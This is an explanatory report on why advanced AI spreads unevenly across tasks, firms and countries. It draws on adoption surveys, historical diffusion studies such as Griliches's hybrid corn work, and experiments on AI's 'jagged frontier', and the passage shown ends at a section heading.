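# The uneven spread of advanced AI: how existing capabilities reach tasks, firms and countries, and what this means for forecasting their effects

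## What it means for AI capability to be unevenly distributed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can already do a great deal of work that most people, firms and countries do not use them for. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. By contrast, in the two weeks to 4 October, 63% of US businesses in health care and social assistance did not use AI for anything, based on their answers to a Census Bureau survey. Tyler Kent's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied), which tracks that survey, shows that nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

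The typical nursing home did not use AI at all over a two-week period, as far as its management knew. No technical barrier prevented it, since a manager could have opened an account with Anthropic or one of its competitors the same day. It is less clear whether the home would have gained much, because it has little code to write and many residents to lift, wash and feed.

Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology among its possible users and across the uses each has for it. Diffusion matters for forecasting because knowing what AI models will be able to do in 2030 is not enough to predict what hospitals, tax offices or farms will be doing with them.

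### From a capability to its effects

Six things have to happen before a new AI capability changes ordinary life. The capability has to exist, a developer has to release it at some price, someone has to adopt it, the adopter has to reorganise work around it, output has to change, and the change has to grow large enough for most people to see.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University describe much the same "long causal chain" in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, and divide it into four stages, two of development and two of diffusion. Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming in a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models, which read and write text, are the capability. A code editor with such a model built in is the product. The early adopters are individuals who use the editor to make simple apps. The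 final stage is "extreme personalization", which presumably means software that people make to fit their own needs.

Differences between people and firms can arise at any stage, starting with the model itself. A model's capability is what it can do when given the task, the tools and enough computing power, and this varies from task to task in unexpected ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called AI's capabilities "jagged". The leading systems at the time answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Firms whose work involves tasks that AI does well therefore have something to adopt, while other firms may not.

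Release has two parts: making a capable model available and turning it into a usable product. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, to its chatbot ChatGPT. Almost a year later, Narayanan and Kapoor point out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, even though the company had aimed more at usability than at a leap in capability. Price probably played a part too. The analyst Benedict Evans, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, wrote that at least 90% of ChatGPT users pay nothing.

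Adopting a technology takes a decision and some learning, but reorganising work around it takes much more, because several parties often have to change together. A doctor can learn to use a chatbot in an evening, whereas a hospital that wants AI to draft its discharge letters has to decide who checks them, who is responsible for mistakes and how the text gets into the patient's record. Spending on training, redesign, data and new procedures is called complementary investment, and a technology yields little without it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the cautionary example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

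Even when AI speeds up a task, output may not increase. If a document has to wait three weeks for a regulator's signature, drafting it faster makes little difference to the client. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in legal services the gain can disappear because both sides in a dispute use AI to produce more argument, without providing more justice to the public.

Each step in the spread of AI takes time, and some steps take much longer than others. A developer can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight. A household that wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers, then for faster connections and more websites, and it learned while it waited. AI removes most of that wait, but people still have to learn to use it and reorganise around it, so they feel pressed to decide about a technology that many of them go on to use very little. AI as Normal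 Technology uses the phrase "deployment is not diffusion" for this gap between release and use.

Few people would disagree with the chain itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor remark that many readers find it almost tautological. Their claim that the later links will stay slow however capable the models become is much more disputable. An AI system that could redesign a workflow, write the new procedures and teach the staff might speed up those links too. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits come from regulation and institutions, not the technology, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

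### How many use it, and how much

An adoption rate is the share of possible users (people, firms or countries) who use a technology at all. Intensity of use is how much each adopter uses it. A statement about adoption is easily mistaken for one about intensity, but the two can differ widely, as the example of an invented town shows.

The share of firms that use AI can be very different from the share of work that AI does. Suppose a town has ten firms with ten workers each, and everyone works 40 hours a week. In five of the firms, two workers each give AI tasks that would otherwise take them four hours a week. Half of the firms use AI, but it does only 40 of the town's 4,000 hours of work, or 1%. A second town also has ten firms and 100 workers, but one firm employs 60 of them and gives AI five-sixths of its work, while the other nine don't use AI. Only a tenth of the firms use AI, but it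 does 2,000 of the 4,000 hours, or half. Weighting firms by their number of workers gives similar adoption rates for the two towns, 50% in the first and 60% in the second, even though AI does fifty times as much work in the second.

Surveys of AI adoption often count users without measuring how much they use AI or what they use it for. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks, so a bakery that asked a chatbot for one slogan counts as much as Anthropic. The scope of the question also matters. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows the share of large companies answering yes rising from around 12% to around 30% within months, during which the wording changed from "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions". Surveys of individuals have similar problems. Most American doctors told the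 American Medical Association that they used AI, but the count included those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about adoption, intensity and effects. The three measures gave different pictures of AI's spread, as the example of the invented towns would suggest. Some 69% of the firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week, though their staff may have used it more. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

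Two more terms come from the history of technology. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place. It doesn't measure how widely the technology is used afterward, so a country can have a short lag and still make little use of the technology for decades. A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Many economists put AI in this class, and if they are right, a single adoption rate for "AI" combines hundreds of separate uses that spread at different speeds.

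### The capability overhang

The gap between what available models can do and what people use them for is called the capability overhang. OpenAI defined it in two ways in the same month. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. A firm that uses AI all day but gains nothing from it has closed the first gap without narrowing the second.

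To estimate the overhang, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while it works towards an answer. It compared only subscribers to one paid plan, so that everyone had the same access. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Among people who actively used ChatGPT's business version every month, 14% had never tried its reasoning models and 19% had never tried its data analysis.

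This is decent evidence that people with identical access use AI very differently. It is a weaker measure of the overhang, because it compares users with one another rather than with what the model could have done for each of them. The median subscriber may have no problem that needs seven times as much thinking. OpenAI describes the measure as an imperfect proxy, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that people should use more of what it sells.

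Evans thinks talk of a gap between what models can do and what people do with them looks like a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that meets a definite demand in a large market. Low use could mean that people have not yet learned to use a valuable tool, or that the tool is not worth much to them. OpenAI's best evidence against Evans's view is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used the more advanced features reported saving more time. But the workers with the most time to save may also be more likely to use those features, so the correlation does not settle the question. The overhang surely includes some unrealised value, but it also includes things that a model can do and nobody needs done.

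### What "broadly felt" can mean

A person who asks when AI's effects will be broadly felt may be asking when most people will use AI, or when it will visibly change national statistics on output, productivity or employment. Or they may want to know when AI will change most people's work or income, whether or not those people use it themselves.

Under the first meaning, the answer in early 2026 depended on the country. Bengio and colleagues reported that over half the population used AI in some countries, but that the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The answer can also depend on the meaning, even within a single firm. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues questioned worked at firms that had AI, but few had noticed any effect from it.

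Changes in national output, working practices and incomes don't have to arrive in a fixed order. A small industry that becomes enormously productive can raise national output while most people work as they did before. Lawyers who use AI to keep up with their opponents may find their working day transformed without any increase in measured productivity. A translator who has never used AI can lose half their income because their clients use it.

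Many disagreements between forecasters start with different measures of AI's spread. If one forecaster says 2027 and another says 2040, the first may be counting users and the second waiting for effects in the productivity statistics, so both could be right. Narayanan and Kapoor found that they and AI enthusiasts disagreed even about how fast the technology was already spreading, which can be observed. They say enthusiasts count the people who have access to a new capability, while they want to know how many people use it, for how long and for what. When the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, asked them what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025.

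Definitions will not settle all of that dispute, because the two camps also disagree about whether more capable AI could overcome the legal and institutional obstacles to its own use. But a forecast that names the quantity it predicts can be checked later. In the four-country survey, for example, executives and employees made conflicting forecasts of the same quantity, employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

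### The remark attributed to William Gibson

Discussions of this subject often quote the science fiction novelist William Gibson as saying that the future is already here, just unevenly distributed. The source of the line is hard to trace. A blogger complained in Crooked Timber's *Famous quotes from nowhere* (2004) that people credited it to Gibson without ever giving an exact reference. Another blogger, in Laboratorium's *Follow that Quote!* (2004), wondered whether Gibson had said it at all, and reproduced a longer version in which the future "arrives in bits and pieces constantly".

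Quotation researchers on the American Dialect Society's mailing list made more progress. O'Toole (2010), in *Modern Proverb*, traced the line to the *Rocky Mountain News* of 1 September 1995, where a journalist credits Gibson. Shapiro (2010), in *Modern Proverb*, replied that an Australian newspaper, the *Courier-Mail*, had printed it three months earlier and credited someone called Doug Kalish. Shapiro then found an older example, preserved in a later post by O'Toole, in the *San Francisco Examiner* of 19 April 1992, which credited Gibson with the words "The future has arrived - it's just not evenly distributed yet."

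Even that is second-hand, since the newspaper was repeating something Gibson had supposedly said elsewhere, and the quotation site WIST, in *Gibson, William*, lists the original use as unconfirmed. But when an interviewer in Scientific American's *Cities in Fact and Fiction* credited Gibson with the line and dated it to 1999, seven years too late for a first use, he corrected neither the attribution nor the date. He called it "a very scalable observation", one that holds for electric light seen from orbit and for a replaced joint in a human skeleton. The attribution is therefore reasonably safe, though the original wording and occasion remain unknown.

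The 1992 version ends in "yet", which makes the remark a forecast that other people will later have what a few have now. The version that caught on leaves out that word and describes the gaps without implying that they will close.

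## How earlier technologies spread within and between countries

Since the 1950s, economists have measured gaps in the use of new technology and whether those gaps close. Much of this work goes back to *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a study of why farmers in some American states adopted a better seed years before farmers in others. The seed, a cross between inbred lines of corn, yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. In Iowa, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Alabama did not reach a tenth of its eventual share until about 1948.

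### The S-shaped curve

In almost every state the share followed a stretched S over time. It rose slowly at first, fastest around the midpoint and slowly again towards the end. Griliches summarised each state's history with a logistic curve:

Y = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here Y is the share of corn land planted with hybrids at time t, and K is the ceiling where that share settles. The parameter b is the speed of adoption, and a sets the curve's position in time. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so Griliches dated the start of adoption in each state to the year it reached 10% of its ceiling.

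Rearranging the formula gives a straight line, ln(Y / (K − Y)) = a + bt, which makes durations easy to calculate. The left side is ln(1/9), or −2.197, when Y is 10% of the ceiling, and ln(9), or 2.197, when Y is 90% of it. The difference is 4.39, and the left side rises by b each year, so Y takes 4.39/b years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, whatever the ceiling is. If b is 0.5, that is about 8.8 years.

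The table gives Griliches's estimates for five states, with the duration worked out from b.

| State | Starting point | Speed (b) | Ceiling (K) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 91% | 6.4 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Louisiana started three years before Alabama but had a much lower ceiling, so it was ahead by one measure and behind by another.

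The South adopted hybrid corn late mostly because of limited supply. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing", because breeders had to develop suitable varieties separately for each locality. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn, where they expected the most profit, and southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids to buy before the mid-1940s. The speed and ceiling of adoption depended more on how much farmers stood to gain. A 20% improvement adds more bushels per acre on land that already yields well, and earns more money on a farm with many acres of corn. Differences in yield and in corn acreage per farm accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states, and for slightly more of the variation in ceilings.

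The curves' excellent fit is somewhat suspect because, by Griliches's account, the official instructions to the state statisticians who compiled the figures amounted to "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." He read their correspondence and concluded that the instructions had made little difference. His estimates of the ceilings are less reliable, because he tried values on graph paper until the points fell roughly on a line. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reported that adoption in the South was still rising towards 70 or 80%, so his earlier ceiling of 53% for Louisiana was probably too low. Ceilings also change when the technology improves. A logistic curve far below its ceiling looks almost the same as exponential growth, which makes it hard to forecast from early data.

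### Why the curve has this shape

Economists have two main kinds of explanation for the S-shaped curve of technology adoption. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), divides the models into those in which users differ from one another and those in which users affect one another.

Models of the first kind, called rank models, start from the fact that some users gain more from a technology than others. Each user adopts it once the gain exceeds the cost. If the cost falls steadily and most users' gains are near the average, the few who gain the most, such as farmers with a lot of good corn land, adopt first. Most users follow, and the few who gain little adopt last. The total number of adopters therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time, even if users never talk to each other.

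The best-known models of the second kind are epidemic models, in which people learn about a technology from those who already use it. In a village of 100 farms, 10 of which use a new seed, there are 10 × 90 = 900 possible pairings of a user with a non-user. With 50 users there are 2,500 pairings, and with 90 users there are 900 again. If new adoptions are proportional to the number of pairings, adoption is fastest at the halfway point and follows the logistic curve, which grows each year by bY(1 − Y/K). The first to adopt are the best informed or best connected, and two otherwise identical farms can adopt years apart because one has a neighbour who adopted earlier.

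Fink and colleagues mention two more ways users can affect one another. The benefit of adopting may shrink as competitors adopt too, or firms may hurry to adopt because the first to do so gains an advantage.

Rank and epidemic models offer different explanations for why a nursing home does not use AI. In a rank model, the home may be right to wait for AI that is cheaper or better at its kind of work, whereas in an epidemic model a demonstration might be enough to persuade its manager to adopt it.

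Both accounts produce an S-shaped curve, so observing one does not show which is right. The evidence from corn partly supports each. Farmers switched faster where hybrids were more profitable, as a rank model would predict, but Griliches also offered an explanation based on learning, that a large difference takes less time to notice than a small one. Iowa's farmers doubted the new seed, and almost all of them tried it first on part of their land. First-time users planted a large share of their land with it only late in the process, presumably because they had seen the results on other farms by then.

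Sociologists studying the same change had asked which individuals adopted first, and explained the differences by education, personality and social standing. Griliches thought these traits could determine which farmer in a district adopted first, but that they largely averaged out between regions. He conceded that the two approaches were hard to separate, because poor corn land and poor farmers were often found together. Profit also mattered outside farming. Griliches cites work by the economist Edwin Mansfield on industrial innovations such as diesel locomotives, in which profitability and the size of the initial investment explained most of the differences in how fast the innovations spread.

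Griliches inferred that hybrid corn probably widened the income gap between regions, because the good corn areas got the seed earlier, adopted it faster and gained more from it. Later economists found something similar between countries, though they had to use a different curve to detect it.

### When the amount of use matters

The logistic curve describes a share of a fixed total, such as the share of corn acres planted with hybrid seed. It suits electricity less well, because a country can keep using more electricity long after every house is connected. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that the logistic pattern disappears once the data include how much people use a technology. They also found that, for a typical technology, countries differ about five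 times as much in their level of use as in income per person.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) developed a way to estimate when a technology arrived in a country from the later growth in its use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to measure how much the country then used it. For example, when the logarithm of telephone lines relative to national income is plotted over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape but different positions. A curve is further to the right if the country got telephones later, and this horizontal shift is the adoption lag. A curve is lower if the country uses fewer telephones even after allowing for the late start, and this vertical shift measures intensity of use.

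Leaving out the terms for income and for general trends, the curve is:

ln(use) = c + gt + h ln(t − v − D)

In this equation, v is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, c sets the height of the line and g is a steady rate of growth. The last term bends the line by adding h/(t − v − D) to the growth rate. With h = 1, it adds 10 percentage points a year ten years after the technology arrives and 2 points after fifty. If the technology's growth in a country is still slowing sharply, it probably arrived there recently. Economists can therefore estimate when a technology arrived even if nobody recorded its first use.

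Merchant shipping shows that a country can adopt a technology later than another but use it more intensively. In a draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. Japan started later than Argentina by these estimates, but later used such ships more intensively. The dates are only approximate because they are inferred from the bend in each country's adoption curve. The fitted curve matches Japan's data poorly because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet.

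Intensity here describes a whole country, so it combines the adoption rate with how much each adopter uses the technology.

### Shorter lags, wider gaps

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. They estimated that differences in adoption timing account for at least a quarter of the variation in income per person between countries.

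Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanised spindles of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country averaged 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. Lags shrank everywhere but faster outside the West, so the gap between a new technology's arrival in rich countries and in poor ones is now much shorter than it was in the 19th century.

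Non-Western countries use technologies less intensively than Western countries, and the gap has grown with each generation of technology. Comin and Mestieri put average use outside the West at 47% of the Western level, but that figure seems too high because the average includes the Western countries themselves. Without them, the same estimates give about 36%. The fitted trend implies that non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 at 55% of the Western level, and one from 1983 at only about a quarter of it.

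The two trends help explain why incomes diverged. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, an increase in the ratio by a factor of 3.9. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a model of economic growth, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, which they count as 75% of the actual divergence. Comin and Mestieri (2013), an earlier version of the paper, put the share at 80%. Late arrival explained about half of the divergence that the model produced for the 19th century. In the 20th century the lags were converging, but differences in intensity kept widening the gap. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial levels, the model would have produced almost the same income ratio in 2000 as in 1820.

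The estimate shows that low use and low income grew together in a way that fits the theory, but it does not show what held use down. Intensity in the model is whatever remains after allowing for the arrival date, national income and general trends, so bad roads, scarce credit or a lobby that protects an older industry could all lower it. Income also affects demand for technology, and the strength of that effect is partly assumed. When Comin and Mestieri allowed demand to rise more than in proportion to income, the share of the divergence they could explain fell to 67%.

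No one has a good explanation for the widening gap in how intensively countries use new technologies. Comin and Mestieri checked whether newer technologies need more capital, or are more often general-purpose technologies, and found no pattern that would explain it. Differences between countries don't readily explain it either, because geography has not changed and the quality of institutions has become more alike. There is better evidence on what makes a country adopt technologies quickly. In a separate study, Comin and Hobijn found that the most important factors were education and skills, the type of government, openness to trade and whether the country had adopted the technology's predecessors.

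### Have the gaps begun to close?

In the WIPO working paper, Fink and colleagues extended this research to newer technologies. They used much the same method and the same number of countries, and added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), bringing the total to 31 technologies. The average lag was 41 years, but they report that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. They also report that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones.

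Both comparisons need adjusting. The data include only two technologies from after 2000, 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The figure of 15 years is closer to the average for everything invented since 1950, which is about 17. The 53% again includes advanced economies, and a regression in the same paper puts developing economies at 44%. Some newer technologies also spread slowly, although the measured lag depends heavily on which event one counts as the invention. Solar power had an average lag of 56 years, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954, and electric cars had one of 37 years, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973.

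The most hopeful finding, from Fink and colleagues, is that developing economies were catching up in how intensively they used technologies invented from 1990 onward. Their average intensity was 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. For technologies invented before 1990, the study found the familiar widening gap. If this catch-up held for digital technology in general, it would reverse a two-century pattern of widening gaps.

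The evidence for a reversal is thin. It rests on those three mobile networks, which are successive versions of one technology. The data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they measure network coverage and are a poor measure of use. Only 23 of the 110 countries had usable estimates for 2G. The internet and personal computers, measured by users and machines, look much more like the older technologies. Even with the advanced economies included, average intensity was about 44% of the advanced level for the internet and 50% for computers.

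### Technologies and countries missing from the data

All these studies describe technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 major technologies from a database of 104 because they had good records in both rich and poor countries, then assumed that these were representative of all technologies invented over the period. The 25 do not include the airship or the supersonic airliner, for example, and a technology that spread through rich countries but never reached poor ones would have been unlikely to make the list. The average lag of 42 years is therefore an estimate of how long a technology takes to arrive if it does arrive, and does not indicate how likely a new one is to arrive.

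The estimates also leave out some countries. Comin and Mestieri kept 65% of their estimates and Fink and colleagues kept 57%. They dropped the rest, which were imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology well before it was invented. These exclusions are probably not random. Comin and Hobijn explain that some of the curves they could not use came from African countries that had gone through decolonisation or civil war. If such countries also tended to adopt late, the estimated average lag is too short.

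These comparisons also favor the newest technologies. The data on 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch, so no country can show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries still without 4G are left out of the average. Spindles have had more than two centuries to spread. This difference must exaggerate the speed-up, but it cannot account for all of it, because the lag also fell among technologies invented before 1890, which all had over a century to spread. Among these, Comin and Mestieri's average lag fell from 130 years for spindles to 36 for cars.

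Hybrid corn took almost ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level of adoption in Kansas, even though it was an unusually good bargain. Griliches cites estimates for Kansas of a 300 to 1,000% return on the extra cost of the seed. The seed needed no new machinery, and a farmer could test it on part of one field.

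## Why AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others

AI may do one task well and fail at another that looks no harder. Researchers call the irregular boundary between the tasks it does well and those it fails at the "jagged frontier". A farmer who tried hybrid corn on part of one field learned roughly what it would do on the rest of the farm, but a firm that tries AI on one task learns much less about how it will do on the next.

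### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "jagged frontier" to describe the results of an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to instruct it.

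About half of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. The assignment had 18 parts, all of a kind that GPT-4 did well. Consultants who had the model completed 12% more of the parts than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. Those who had scored below average on the baseline task improved on that score by 43%, and those who had scored above average improved by 17%.

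The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes of interviews with staff. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The figures looked sufficient, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it, presumably because many of them trusted GPT-4's fluent recommendation.

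The experiment is good evidence that there was a boundary between tasks GPT-4 could do well and tasks it could not, and that skilled professionals could not reliably tell which side a task was on. It does not measure how much of a consultant's work fell on each side, because the researchers chose the tasks knowing how GPT-4 would do, and only one was a task it could not do well.

The boundary has since moved a long way. GPT-4 had failed to combine one spreadsheet with a few interviews, and it was long out of date by the time *Organization Science* published the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2026. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), a newsletter post by one of the study's co-authors, describes a November 2026 test of a much newer model. Ethan Mollick asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service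 that tells equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester.

Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are mostly in taste and judgement, and no longer in simple errors. Another assignment was to make a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but detected none of them itself. These are one user's impressions of a handful of projects, and Mollick stopped the business before finding out whether Fable could run it.

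### Answers that a computer can check

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring takes little time or money when a computer can do it. For example, a computer can run tests on code the model writes, and the proof checker Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every logical step follows.

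AI has accordingly gone furthest in mathematics. In November 2026, it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, had heard that month of a Lean proof made with Claude but had not yet covered it.

No program can tell whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the better proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for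 human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models on other tests, were near chance. Guessing could explain almost every model's score.

The test is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The right answers are also less certain than a proof, because Baig and colleagues estimate that the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. Still, the pairs were chosen for being clear-cut, so a model that had learned to share the experts' judgement should have scored well above chance.

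Models do much better at research judgement when experiments supply the answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI programmer ran them and reported the results, and the model then designed the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score using 2.3 times less compute (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. But Sherburn chose the problems, so the test did not measure how well models choose them, which is the hardest part of research to score.

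*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. The results of *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern less well. It had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the field but fell far short on concrete approaches. This may reflect how the test works, since a good approach that no human tried would get no credit.

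### What the models have practised

Models also do better on tasks for which they have more training data. The internet has enormous amounts of code and mathematics, along with discussions of the mistakes in them. It has far less about how an editor decides what to cut, or how a nurse can tell that a resident is about to fall.

Developers add to this with training material of their own, and their choices affect which tasks a model does well. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Both companies can draw on the same public internet, so their models' different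 strengths probably come from what each company chose to train for.

A model can also get good at a test without getting equally good at the work the test represents. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, and published some of them. Mercor, which sells training data and tests to AI developers, added tasks to the benchmark that it keeps private. Every model on its leaderboard did worse on the private tasks.

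| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's private tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Some of the models were probably trained on the public tasks or very similar ones. The private tasks may also be harder, which would lower every score, but it is less clear why that would make Gemini lose twice as many points as Fable, which had the lowest public score of the five and the highest private one. Mercor, however, has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are not enough.

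### Context that nobody has written down

A new employee learns a lot that isn't written down, such as which client hates bar charts, whereas a model has only what its user gives it or what it can look up. Programming suits models partly because a codebase contains most of what a programmer needs to know about it. For example, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn his small keyboard, which had a few light-up keys, into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this, but Fable found what it needed in the code of the keyboard's two control apps, including how to change the colours of the keys, and wrote six games.

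Epoch AI's office work was less well documented. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and judged the results as they would a colleague's. They asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style. The result was cluttered, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. The model had to work out for itself what the examples had in common. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at asking questions when missing information could change the outcome. This would help with some undocumented work, but less where the employee has never put the answer into words.

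An experiment from early 2025 suggests that even a codebase omits some of the information needed to work on it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI (METR, 2026). Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Economists had predicted that AI would make the tasks 39% shorter, and machine-learning experts 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

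One plausible reason for the slowdown is that these developers knew their projects well from years of work, so explaining a task to the AI and correcting its answer could take longer than doing the task themselves. The sample was small, though, and one developer kept some tasks out of the study, including those that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI and large, open-ended ones where AI might have helped more (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*).

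This problem had become severe by METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

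METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit, because the developers who expected most from AI stayed away. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without it, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Measurements of task time had also become unreliable, because developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, or ran several agents at once.

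METR therefore began to redesign the study, considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomizing AI access by developer instead of by task. The slowdown found in 2025 applies to early-2025 tools used by the people who needed help least, and METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026. The tasks that developers withheld from the study also show that they had formed their own views, right or wrong, of which tasks AI does well, and were arranging their work accordingly.

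### Long tasks and the arithmetic of reliability

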